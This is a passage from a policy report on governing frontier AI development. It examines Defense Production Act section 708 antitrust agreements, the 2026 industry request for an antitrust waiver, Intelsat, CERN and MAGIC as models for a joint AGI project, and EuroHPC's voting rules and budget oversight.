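5. A federal employee attends every meeting held to carry out the agreement. Participants keep minutes and other records, which the agencies can inspect.
6. The attorney general and the FTC monitor the agreement, and the attorney general reports to Congress at least once a year. The attorney general or the official in charge can change or end the agreement at any time. The defence then no longer covers anything the companies do afterwards.
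7. The agreement expires after five years unless the officials repeat their findings.

Companies get a defence in court, not complete immunity. A company using it must prove that its conduct was within the scope of the approved agreement, and it loses the defence if its purpose was to break antitrust law.

Section 708 is still in force. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* sets most of the Act to expire on 30 September 2026 but exempts Section 708. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014) lists the antitrust protection among the parts Congress made permanent. The wider Act was still in use in October, when the administration turned to it to increase fuel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

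President Trump invoked section 708 for munitions in June, making the required finding in a memorandum of 11 June that is quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, said that voluntary agreements would let companies "communicate and work together, essentially collude", according to Roque's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act* (2026). Cadenazzi had been working on an agreement since about the previous September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, so the preparation had taken around nine months. The law allows a quicker route only after an event that degrades or destroys critical infrastructure.

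### Would section 708 cover an AI slowdown?

In 2009 Congress removed the words about expanding production capacity from the main clause of section 708, which now refers simply to the national defence. The section's title still mentions expanding capacity, which makes it an odd basis for an agreement to produce less. But a president who thought an uncontrolled model might attack power grids could plausibly make the finding the section requires. A court might disagree, and nobody seems to have tried this for AI.

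In the invented example, an approved agreement would protect A, B and C if the hospital chain sued them over the three-month delay. If A had contracted to supply its next model by a certain date, and the delay took place during an emergency, A could also defend against a breach-of-contract claim by arguing that the agreement had caused the breach.

The patients' charity could comment on the draft, attend the open meetings and read the transcripts, apart from classified passages, trade secrets and other exempt material. If officials withheld a transcript, the charity could ask a federal court in Washington to review it, and the officials would have to justify keeping it secret. Few of the bodies examined so far give an unaffiliated outsider as much access.

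The charity would have much less influence over the decision. Section 708 requires advisory committees to include "representatives of the public", but officials don't have to create any committees, and the law gives these representatives no vote on the agreement. If C got its exemption, the charity could ask the attorney general to intervene. The attorney general could change or end the agreement, but ending it would let all three companies start training.

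Losing permission to slow down therefore differs from losing a subsidy. Sematech's members would have lost money if Congress had withdrawn the grant, but AI developers who lose their permission may no longer want to slow down anyway.

### The 2026 waiver request

In his September essay proposing to pace the frontier, Dario Amodei suggested that developers could agree to limit training compute, training runs and the use of AI to build better AI. He acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government support, and a footnote mentioned "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Business Today reports that Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver for safety coordination.

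By contrast, Sam Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already been talking for several weeks. Lehane thought that no waiver was necessary. The talks seemed to be about safety cooperation rather than a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

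The two companies may disagree less than it appears. Rivals can probably tell each other about a dangerous vulnerability under existing law, as Lehane says. Amodei's limits on training are legally riskier, and Anthropic had more reason to ask for antitrust protection if it hoped to agree on such limits.

On 18 September four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, in a federal court in California, seeking triple damages and an injunction. According to Stan, the plaintiffs cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead anyway as evidence of intent. They do not claim that the safety worries are fake.

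A court has not yet decided whether there was an agreement, and executives who praise one another's essays may not have made one. But when companies ask for permission in public, outsiders can object before the decision. A lawsuit that treats the request as a confession gives the next group a reason to ask privately. The plaintiffs themselves want governments to set binding safety rules with public accountability, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Collusion?*.

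David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, dismissed the request. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to slow down if they thought they should, and to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended so that they could "form a cartel". He is right that a company may delay its own model without permission, but one that does so alone may fall behind, which is why Amodei wanted coordination. Sacks also suggested that the two companies could agree not to build superintelligence, but an agreement like that seems likely to need antitrust advice.

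Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also oppose an exemption and call the demand for one a ruse. Unlike Sacks, they want a structure for safety talks, which they present as a stopgap until Washington has better leadership. Their distinction between organising the talks and changing the law is useful because an exemption could outlast the emergency that justified it.

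### Guidance instead of an exemption

Officials were mostly unsympathetic to an exemption but willing to discuss safety. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left room for safety work and said any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. Mondaq reports that the department was also considering new guidance.

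Reports differ on how broad an exemption the companies wanted. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* calls Amodei's proposal narrow, but adds that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies feared it would strengthen the largest developers.

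The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to antitrust experts of varied politics. Most of the replies published in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, and many welcomed agency guidance. One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting the agencies weigh safety against competition at all, and preferred guidance because officials can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. A third wanted regulation before release, arguing that developers had already shown that their incentives do not protect the public. At least one would accept an exemption for explicit coordination, to avoid a slippery slope.

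The case for guidance is good, but companies now have little of it. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They sought public comment on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer. Ferguson himself complained that the withdrawal had left businesses "in the dark".

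A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask it to state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge the plan. The department publishes the request and its answer, but normally only after it has decided. Neither a letter nor guidance binds a state attorney general or a private plaintiff, so the four consumers could have sued even if the department had approved of everything the companies said.

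Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks that companies have more room than the debate about a waiver suggests. According to Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. More protection does tend to come with more supervision:

| Route | What the companies gain | What outsiders gain |
|---|---|---|
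| Cooperative research notice | Rule of reason and lower damages | A public notice of the venture and its members |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's stated intention | The published request and answer |
| Section 708 agreement | A defence in court | Comments, open meetings and transcripts, with exceptions |

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed another route, which would protect companies that share information about cyber or biological threats, Chinese attempts to steal data, or loss of control over AI. Asianet Newsable cites a report that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The proposal would help one laboratory warn another, but as described it would not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development.

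The comparable law on cybersecurity shows how fragile such protection can be. A stopgap funding bill extended it only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). A short term can help outsiders, because companies have to come back and justify the protection, but tying the expiry date to budget negotiations leaves little time to debate the protection's merits.

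American permission would not settle the matter in Europe either. Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that developers could discuss common safety standards under EU competition law if they structured the talks carefully and did not obstruct new competitors. An agreement to limit output or protect established companies would be much harder to defend.

### Conditions that would give outsiders a role

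The leading AI developers raise far more from investors than Sematech received from Congress, so a grant of that size would give a government little influence over them. Offering legal permission would give it more influence, but only over companies that think they need it. OpenAI says it does not need permission for its current talks. Its view may change if the *Buist* case goes badly, or if the talks move from safety research to limits on training.

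Section 708 already requires records, official supervision and an expiry date. To let outsiders affect the result, Congress or the officials who approve an agreement would need to add conditions such as these:

- The companies publish every exemption and the reasons for it before it takes effect, leaving out only details that would be dangerous to reveal.
- People whom the companies did not choose hold voting seats, and the agreement cannot be relaxed without the consent of some of them.
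- Anyone materially affected can ask the attorney general to review an exemption, and the attorney general has to reply within a few days.

The voting seats matter most and would be the hardest to agree on, because the hospital chain and the charity would each want one.

These conditions should be part of the agreement that the government approves, because a company can use the section 708 defence only if it followed the agreement's terms. If the terms let any two of the three developers grant an exemption, C can start training and keep its defence. If they also require a public member's consent and C starts without it, C could face the hospitals' lawsuit over the original delay without that defence.

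## Intelsat and CERN as models for a joint AI project

A government that allows rival developers to work together can attach conditions. If several governments built advanced AI together, they would have to agree on the conditions among themselves, probably in a treaty. People who propose such a project usually model it on an organisation that governments have already run together. The most common models are Intelsat, which operated the first global network of communications satellites, and CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

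Most of the proposals aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly any intellectual job as well as the most capable people.

### Governments and telephone companies in one organisation

In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that set up Intelsat. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) says the US government wanted a quick success in the space race and feared that AT&T would otherwise build a network for rich countries only. In return for starting with 60.1% of the votes, the United States promised to negotiate permanent terms later, and the members agreed on them in 1971.

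Under the permanent terms, each country took part in two ways. Its government was a party to the treaty, and either the government or a telecommunications operator it named signed a second agreement. This signatory invested in the satellites, paid to use them and shared the earnings. Most signatories were state telephone companies, but the American one, COMSAT, was a private corporation listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

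The treaty, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), created four organs:

| Organ | Who sat in it | Votes | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | Governments | One each | Amend the treaty, confirm the director general, recommend policy |
| Meeting of Signatories | Operators | One each | Set general rules on access, capacity and charges |
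| Board of Governors | Larger operators and groups of smaller ones | Weighted by use | Approve budgets, contracts, satellites and charges |
| Executive | Director general and staff | None | Manage the system |

The treaty calls the Assembly the principal organ, but governments normally met in it only every two years and could only make recommendations on most questions. They could not overrule the Board on a contract or a budget, because the treaty barred each organ from interfering with another's powers. The Board did have to consider the Assembly's resolutions and report what it had done about them and why, much as GIFCT's board must reply to its advisers. Unlike those advisers, the governments could also vote to amend the treaty or refuse to confirm a new director general, though only the Board could dismiss a director general, and only for cause.

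People who made telephone calls had no seat on Intelsat's governing bodies. If they thought calls abroad cost too much, they had to complain to their telephone company, or to the government that often owned it. A non-signatory company that used the satellites could complain through the Board, and the Meeting of Signatories would then give its opinion.

### One vote on the Board of Governors

Intelsat recalculated each signatory's investment share every year based on its share of the traffic. Signatories that used the satellites more had to invest more, received more of the earnings and had more votes on the Board. Small signatories could combine their shares to qualify for a seat, and up to five regional groups could each send a governor regardless of how much they used the system. According to SpaceNews, the Board had 27 governors by 2001, and Brazil, Portugal and Uruguay formed one of the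 groups.

The governors tried to agree unanimously. If they failed, a proposal of substance could pass in either of two ways:

- By weight: at least four governors supported it, and together they held at least two-thirds of the votes.
- By headcount: all the governors except at most three supported it, whatever their share of the votes.

Suppose 27 governors had to decide whether to order a new satellite, and the three largest operators opposed it. COMSAT's 20.2% was its real investment share in March 1994, but the other figures are illustrative. The example also treats investment and voting shares as equal, although votes actually reflected only some kinds of traffic.

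| Governor | Share of votes | Position |
|---|---|---|
| COMSAT | 20.2% | Against |
| Operator X | 12% | Against |
| Operator Y | 8% | Against |
| 24 other governors | 59.8% | For |

The proposal fails by weight because its supporters hold less than two-thirds of the votes, but it passes by headcount because only three governors oppose it. If one more governor, with 1% of the votes, joined the opponents, it would fail both tests. The three largest operators therefore needed a fourth to block a proposal. Many small operators together still could not block one if the governors who supported it held two-thirds of the votes.

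The Intelsat treaty also capped each governor at 40% of the votes and divided any excess equally among the others. Even an operator with half the traffic could not block a proposal alone, because the other 26 governors were enough to pass it regardless of their voting shares.

This was a real concession by the United States. Under the 1964 agreements, its share could never fall below 50.5%, so it could veto any decision. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed another 12.5% of the votes, which meant some European support. But for budgets, contracts and launches, that requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

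### What happened to public control in 2001

From 1984 the United States allowed other satellite companies to compete with Intelsat, and fibre-optic cables later took much of the telephone traffic. Rivals complained that Intelsat often paid no tax and was immune from lawsuits, while people inside the organisation thought its intergovernmental decisions took too long. According to GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004), Intelsat announced in 1999 that it would become a private company.

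Congress wanted to set the terms of Intelsat's privatisation. While a bill was pending, Intelsat's Board warned that the United States might be expelled if it violated the treaty, and told managers to look into basing the new company elsewhere, SpaceNews reported. Congress passed the ORBIT Act in March 2000 anyway. The Act made Intelsat's licences for the American market conditional on its becoming a for-profit company with directors largely independent of the old signatories. A treaty with well over a hundred members gave Intelsat little protection against the legislature that controlled one of its most important markets.

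Until July 2001, the member governments' telecom operators voted on every Intelsat budget and large contract. A private company then took over the satellites, and the 148 governments could only monitor a short list of duties. They kept a small organisation called ITSO to check that the company maintained global coverage and honoured its commitments to poor countries that depended on it.

The company then changed hands several times. In 2004 its board approved a sale to four private investors, which would end the former signatories' ownership. In 2007 its private-equity owners agreed to sell 76% of it to another investment firm, BC Partners (SpaceNews, 2007). The boards of Intelsat and SES, a Luxembourg satellite operator, later unanimously approved a takeover by SES, on terms included in ITSO's *Coodinator References* (2026). Directors and shareholders made these decisions, and the governments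 that had founded Intelsat were involved mainly as regulators.

Customers may well have gained from the competition that preceded privatisation. But GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* had found that most governments and signatories in developing countries worried about their access to basic services. Privatising an AI project would add a risk, because whoever bought the model's weights could copy them and run them anywhere. An AI treaty would need to specify from the start who can approve such a sale.

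### The proposal for an Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill and Hadshar use Intelsat to argue that several governments can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding. The United States had the technology to build a system alone, but chose to work with partners because a shared network would give it more influence abroad. Its allies got access to the technology and some say in how Intelsat ran it.

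MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge limits to the comparison with Intelsat. AGI would matter much more to armed forces than communications satellites did, which makes sharing it harder. Governments also had long experience of telecommunications and had developed much of the satellite technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. But the United States depends on allies for parts of the chip supply chain, so they could bargain for better terms than Europe got in 1964. MacAskill and Hadshar do not claim that an international project is the right way to build AGI, and they leave membership and voting shares open.

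MacAskill filled in those details in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), but warned that his plan was "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". He proposed nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban training runs above 10^27 computing operations unless the project approved them.

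Votes would follow equity:

- The United States would hold 52%.
- The eight other founders would hold 15% between them.
- Countries "in good standing", which mainly means that they respect the limit on training, would share 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population.
- Other members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

Only countries would vote. A company could own equity and collect profits, but it would mainly be a contractor. The project would hire one or more developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Intelsat's operators had votes on the Board, so this design gives companies less formal power than Intelsat did.

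A contractor can still have a lot of practical power, because it knows the system better than its customer does. For Intelsat's first years under the permanent treaty, COMSAT managed the satellites under contract. COMSAT had to keep Intelsat's secretary general informed, and he could observe its major contract negotiations. But the treaty barred him from taking part in them or supervising COMSAT, which answered to the Board. An AI project would need staff who could understand what the developer told them and could order the developer to stop.

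### How much of the vote the United States would have

MacAskill's design requires a simple majority for routine decisions, so the United States could make them alone. It requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, including which company gets the contract, when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights and whether to give the intellectual property to a private company. In MacAskill's summary, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), but the draft treaty at the end of the same note omits this requirement.

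The omission could matter a lot, because companies cannot vote. If they bought the whole 23% on offer, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, even counting the share reserved for countries in good standing. Assuming that non-voting equity is excluded from the count, which MacAskill doesn't specify, the American share of the votes would be 52 ÷ 77, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds.

| Who buys the 23% | American share of votes | Extra equity needed for a major decision |
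|---|---|---|
| Companies buy all of it | 67.5% | None |
| Companies and countries buy half each | 58.8% | 7 points |
| Countries buy all of it | 52% | 14.7 points |

Under the draft treaty, the United States might be able to deploy a model without the support of any ally, and its position would grow stronger as companies bought more equity. The requirement that six founders agree would prevent this, so it should be in the treaty itself.

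MacAskill describes the treaty as interim, like Intelsat's 1964 agreement. The members would agree on permanent terms within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The promise of new terms was valuable in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. An American lead in AGI might grow instead, as MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge. America's partners could then have very little to bargain with when the talks began.

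MacAskill therefore adds technical safeguards. The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, and nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Data centres would have kill switches that all the founders' leaders could use. If this worked, four founders could stop the United States from taking the model for itself, whatever their share of the votes. However, he proposes the encryption only "if technically feasible", and half the computing power would be in the United States.

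In the invented example, Company C would be a contractor at most, so it would lose its vote on its own exemption from the three-month delay, which the patients' charity would welcome. But pausing a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the American government might be able to end the delay by itself unless the project's safety policy, which needs a two-thirds vote, prevented it. A charity in Manchester could lobby the British government and win its support without changing the outcome.

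MacAskill admits that his list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but he thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. Non-member countries in good standing would get a share of profits, limited access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. But the members would decide who was in good standing, so a country that criticised the project would have reason to worry about losing those benefits.

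### CERN's council

CERN has about two dozen member states, mostly European. Each sends two delegates to the governing council, one for its government and one for its scientists, and the two share a single vote. Contributions depend on national income. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget but has the same vote as Estonia, an arrangement very different from Intelsat's. Most decisions need only a simple majority, although the delegates usually look for consensus. The council appoints and can dismiss the director-general.

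A voter in Portugal can influence CERN only indirectly. She helps elect a parliament, the parliament supports a government, and a minister instructs the delegates, who cast one of two dozen votes. Hardly anyone chooses a party for its policy on particle physics. The ministers can also blame one another for an unpopular decision, which is another case of Bovens's problem of many hands.

This long route occasionally works. In May 2009 Austria's science minister, Johannes Hahn, announced that the country would leave CERN to save money. Physicists protested, and within two weeks Chancellor Werner Faymann overruled him. Their task was unusually easy because the decision to leave belonged to one government, whose head could reverse it. To change how CERN spends its budget, they would have had to persuade governments in other countries as well.

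Outsiders can accept such a weak connection partly because CERN is so open. Its founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Physicists in non-member countries can read them and object. An AI project could not promise the same openness because its results might include dangerous capabilities and ways around a model's safeguards. Outsiders would therefore depend much more on their delegates.

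### Expert boards in CERN for AI

In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, tried to adapt CERN's model. Its design has a board for the members and two boards of experts.

Many government delegates to Intelsat's Assembly and CERN's council cannot judge technical claims by themselves, and expert boards would help them. CERN's council already takes advice from a scientific policy committee. If the managers of an AI project tell delegates that a model is safe, the delegates need independent experts they can ask about that claim.

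Like the prize-winners Hassabis wants on his board, these experts could not settle how much risk patients should accept. How they are appointed also matters, because a member board can choose people who will agree with it, while experts who choose their own successors are accountable to nobody. To avoid this, universities or patients' groups could nominate some of the experts, with the member board having only a limited right to refuse them.

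### MAGIC, and what it leaves out

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis make the most ambitious of these proposals in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other training runs above a threshold. The paper suggests 10^24 computing operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's threshold. Cloud-computing companies would have to block larger runs, and member states would verify one another's enforcement.

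Researchers in the joint project would first try to build provably safe models as capable as existing ones. They would move to more capable systems only if they succeeded, and would otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues also want member states to share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines.

The MAGIC proposal covers security in much more detail than who would be in charge. Scientists would work in separate compartments on computers with no connection to the internet. They would sign non-disclosure agreements, which they could go to prison for breaking, and could not do similar work after leaving. The project would vet research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. A country could therefore give up its own advanced AI and still not find out what MAGIC was building.

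The paper proposes no voting rule, governing board or outside overseer. It does not specify who would appoint MAGIC's director, who could order a training run to stop or where somebody could complain. *Taking control* (2023) also recommends MAGIC, and would have research go ahead once "world leaders and AI experts" had judged it safe and beneficial. It claims that MAGIC would give the world "democratic oversight", but many world leaders have never won a free election, and voters do not choose AI experts.

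Hausenloy and colleagues present one vision of the future and say they do not deal with its political feasibility or the laws needed to enforce the ban. But a monopoly makes these gaps harder to fill later. It would remove two of the accountability mechanisms on Grant and Keohane's list, since customers could not go elsewhere and there would be no similar organisation that could refuse to cooperate. Secrecy would weaken a third, public reputation. If a MAGIC scientist believed that her managers had missed a danger, she would have nobody outside to report it to under this design, and she could go to prison for telling a journalist.

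### The five questions applied to the treaty bodies

In all these designs, those with power over the managers are mostly governments. Governments are outsiders from a developer's point of view, but they are members of the project and may own part of it. Citizens of member countries have a representative only if their government acts as one, and people in other countries have none.

| Question | Intelsat until 2001 | CERN | Intelsat for AGI (2026) | MAGIC |
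|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand information? | Governments and operators | Member states; results are public | Not set out in detail | Unspecified |
| Who can demand answers? | Governments, about their resolutions | Member states | Governments on the board | Unspecified |
| What can they block or change? | The treaty; operators voted on budgets and contracts | Budgets and programmes | Major decisions, if enough founders refuse | Unspecified |
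| Whom can they remove? | The director general, through the Board | The director-general | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Who chose them? | Governments | Governments | Governments | Unspecified |

Like CERN, CERN for AI would give its members a board. The two expert boards would also provide information and answers.

### Do delegates answer to the public?

One objection is that a delegate answers to a ministry, whose aims may differ from the public's. Intelsat is good evidence of this problem. According to GAO's *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996), the State Department, the Commerce Department and the Federal Communications Commission jointly decided how COMSAT should vote, after hearing its views. A member of the public who disliked the result could hardly tell which agency to blame.

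In other countries the conflict of interest was stronger, because many signatories were also the regulators who decided whether competing satellite companies could enter their markets. They had money in Intelsat, so each new competitor they admitted could reduce their own earnings. Members of an AGI project on Intelsat's model would be in the same position, since they would own equity in the project and also enforce the ban on everyone else's large training runs. A finance ministry that expected a share of the profits might be slow to support a long delay for safety.

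The usual reply is that a treaty body needs its members' consent to survive. Governments can withhold money or leave, as Austria nearly did with CERN, and voters can punish a government that supports an organisation they oppose. Intelsat became a private company partly because rich countries no longer had much reason to support it.

But consent gives the most power to the members whose departure would do the most damage to the organisation. CERN could have carried on without Austria, which paid only about 2% of its budget. MacAskill's project would probably collapse if the United States left. If New Zealand left, it would lose its right to buy the most advanced chips, and it would still have to obey the limit on training or be cut off from trade in AI. Other members would therefore have little reason to believe a threat by New Zealand to leave.

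Some people would avoid delegates altogether by having governments leave AGI to companies, encourage people around the world to buy shares in them, and tighten corporate governance rules. Shareholders can vote out directors, a power that Portuguese voters do not have over a CERN delegate. But shareholders' votes would depend on their wealth, and the patients' charity would have to compete with pension funds for influence.

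A treaty could also make delegates easier to hold to account at home by requiring each government to publish its votes and the instructions behind them, with a short delay for anything dangerous to reveal. Denmark offers a stronger precedent, since its ministers seek a mandate from a parliamentary committee before important European Union negotiations. If the nine founders adopted that practice for major decisions, the British charity could lobby members of Parliament before the vote on deploying a model. An urgent decision to stop a training run could go ahead without a mandate, because waiting for nine parliaments might take too long.

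## EuroHPC and the European Parliament

Each year the European Parliament examines the accounts of EuroHPC, the EU's shared supercomputing body, and decides whether to approve how it spent its money. EU voters elect the Parliament directly. CERN has no parliament, so a Portuguese voter who wants it to change course has to work through her own government.

EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, an EU body with its own staff and budget whose costs the EU shares with partners. Its public members are the EU (represented by the European Commission), all 27 member states and several other countries, including Norway and Iceland. The 2021 founding regulation, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also names two private members, both associations of companies and research organisations. One is for supercomputing and the other is for data, AI and robotics.

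### Who gets time on the supercomputers

EuroHPC buys supercomputers, and national computing centres run them. It owns the most powerful machines, such as JUPITER in Jülich, Germany, and the EU covers up to half the cost of buying and running them. It shares ownership of mid-range machines with the countries that host them, and the EU pays at most 35% of the cost of those machines.

The EU gets computing time on each machine in proportion to what it paid for it. EuroHPC sets the rules for those hours, and the host country (or the group of countries that shared the cost) gets the rest. Researchers normally apply for the EU's hours through continuously open calls, and other experts review their proposals. Public bodies pay nothing, and small companies can use the machines free for their own innovation projects. Companies that want time for commercial purposes pay market prices and can have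 at most a fifth of the EU's hours on any machine.

Peer review has exceptions. EuroHPC's Governing Board can write separate access rules for projects that the EU considers strategic. If the EU asks, the executive director must also give emergency services direct access, and do the same for work that the EU considers essential to its security and defence. A scientist who loses computing time to one of these projects could not learn why from a reviewer's report.

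The 2021 regulation also required that use of the supercomputers "focus on civilian applications". The version adopted in January 2026 omits that phrase, so EuroHPC has moved further from CERN's ban on military work.

### AI factories and gigafactories

In 2024 EuroHPC began setting up AI factories, which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help start-ups and researchers use it. It chose the first seven hosts that December, and by October 2025 it had chosen 19 AI factories in 16 countries.

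According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), even the most advanced AI factories will mainly be able to develop middle-range models. The regulation therefore allows EuroHPC to support gigafactories, which are meant to train and run very large models. The regulation took effect on 20 January 2026, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). The European Commission planned to open the official call for gigafactories in the first quarter of that year.

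The amendment raised the EU's maximum contribution to EuroHPC from €3.08 billion to €4.12 billion, provided that participating countries at least match it. But public money will probably pay for only a minority of each gigafactory. The EU can cover up to 17% of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computing infrastructure, and one or more governments must contribute at least as much. A consortium, normally of companies, covers the rest and all the running costs.

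Suppose the computing infrastructure costs €4 billion, the EU pays the maximum and governments pay the minimum:

| Funder | Contribution | Share of computing time |
|---|---|---|
| EU | €680 million | 17% |
| Governments | €680 million | 17% |
| Consortium | €2,640 million | 66% |

The regulation gives public funders computing time in proportion to their contributions and leaves the rest to the consortium. EuroHPC's access rules apply only to the EU's 17% share. That time is free for public bodies, for smaller companies' innovation projects and for some EU-funded industrial research. EuroHPC can also give it to European projects that develop open frontier models, and would choose those projects through an EU-wide competition. If one type of user gets far too little time compared with demand, the board must correct the imbalance, but only within the EU's share.

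### When money buys votes

The Governing Board has one representative from the Commission and one from each participating country. The Commission holds half of the votes and must cast them as a block, so the board can't decide anything without it. How the countries divide the other half depends on the subject:

| Decision | How countries' votes count | What a proposal needs |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing the director; access rules for supercomputers | Equally | The Commission, and countries with half of the countries' votes |
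| Choosing hosts and gigafactory consortia; access rules for gigafactories | By number and population, EU members only | The Commission, and 55% of those members with 65% of their population |
| Buying or selling a particular supercomputer; matters concerning a gigafactory's public governance body | By contribution | 75% of all votes |

Suppose Germany provides 60% of the governments' money for a gigafactory and the Netherlands 40%. The Commission then has 50% of the votes, Germany 30% and the Netherlands 20%, while countries that paid nothing have no vote. The Commission and Germany can pass a proposal with 80%, but the Commission and the Netherlands have only 70%, which is not enough. Germany alone can therefore block any decision in this category. Intelsat, by contrast, allowed a nearly unanimous board to overrule its largest investors.

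When the board writes the general access rules for supercomputers, each country's vote has the same weight whatever the country contributes, so Estonia's counts as much as Germany's, as on CERN's council. For gigafactories, population also matters, so Germany, France and Italy could together block a change to the access rules even if every other country wanted it.

### What the private members can decide

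EuroHPC's private members can't vote on the Governing Board, but their chairs may attend and speak as observers. This is roughly the reverse of the arrangement at GIFCT, where companies vote and outsiders advise.

Their advice still has some influence because they give it early. They draft EuroHPC's research agenda and can appoint up to half the members of two advisory groups, one on research and innovation and one on quantum technologies. The board appoints all the members of a third group, which advises on what machines to buy. A company could help write a research agenda that later brings it a grant, which is one reason for governments to keep the final vote.

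The advisory groups must also consult anyone with an interest in the field, which in practice probably means laboratories and technology companies. The founding regulation reserves no seat for patients, consumers or civil society groups.

Companies have much more power in a gigafactory. Firms that belong to EuroHPC's private members may join a consortium, which would run the facility and control most of its computing time. They would get that power by investing, without needing a vote in EuroHPC.

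### The 2024 budget, from accounts to discharge

The latest completed review covers 2024. The Parliament's formal approval of a year's spending, called discharge, came about sixteen months after that year ended:

1. EuroHPC had until 1 July 2025 to adopt its final accounts.
2. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, examined them. Its report appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 31 October.
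3. Directors of joint undertakings answer questions from the Parliament's budgetary control committee and the Council's budget committee, normally between December and the end of January.
4. On 2 March 2026 the Council, in which ministers from the member states meet, adopted its recommendation on the discharge.
5. The Parliament voted on 29 April.

The European Parliament's *Discharge 2024* (2026) gives the dates of the last two steps. Parliament granted discharge to every EU institution and body except the Council, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament grants 2024 discharge to Commission, with caveats* (2026).

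The European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings for the 2024 financial year* (2025) had given EuroHPC clean opinions. Its accounts were reliable, and its revenue and payments were legal and regular in all material respects. The auditors also described several problems:

- EuroHPC had made advance payments to a supplier whose finances had since come into doubt, and estimated that it could be affected by as much as €88.4 million.
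- It had committed only 22% of its 2024 budget for investments under Digital Europe, one of the EU programmes that fund it.
- It had not filled 14 of the 39 posts it was supposed to fill by the end of 2023.
- Its private members had contributed €2.8 million towards a target of €900 million.

Private contributions are low mostly because the rules let private members contribute only by bearing some of the costs of certain innovation projects, which are a tiny part of EuroHPC's work. They can't contribute to the purchase of supercomputers or to AI factories, which make up about 70% of that work. The problem also predates the current programme. Science Business' *Joint undertakings have mixed success securing private resources* reported on an earlier audit, which found that private members had provided €18.4 million of a promised €420 million. By the end of 2024 that figure had reached only €20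 million.

The European Parliament repeated much of this in April. It criticised EuroHPC's recruitment, its weak use of its budget and the lack of private money. According to its own summary, the Parliament also asked all the joint undertakings to publish declarations of interest for members of their governing bodies, and to adopt a common way of measuring results that covers more than compliance with financial rules. The request about measuring results could matter more for outsiders. If EuroHPC had to report who benefited from its machines, members of the Parliament could question the director about that as well as about unspent money.

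### What EuroHPC fixed, and what it could not

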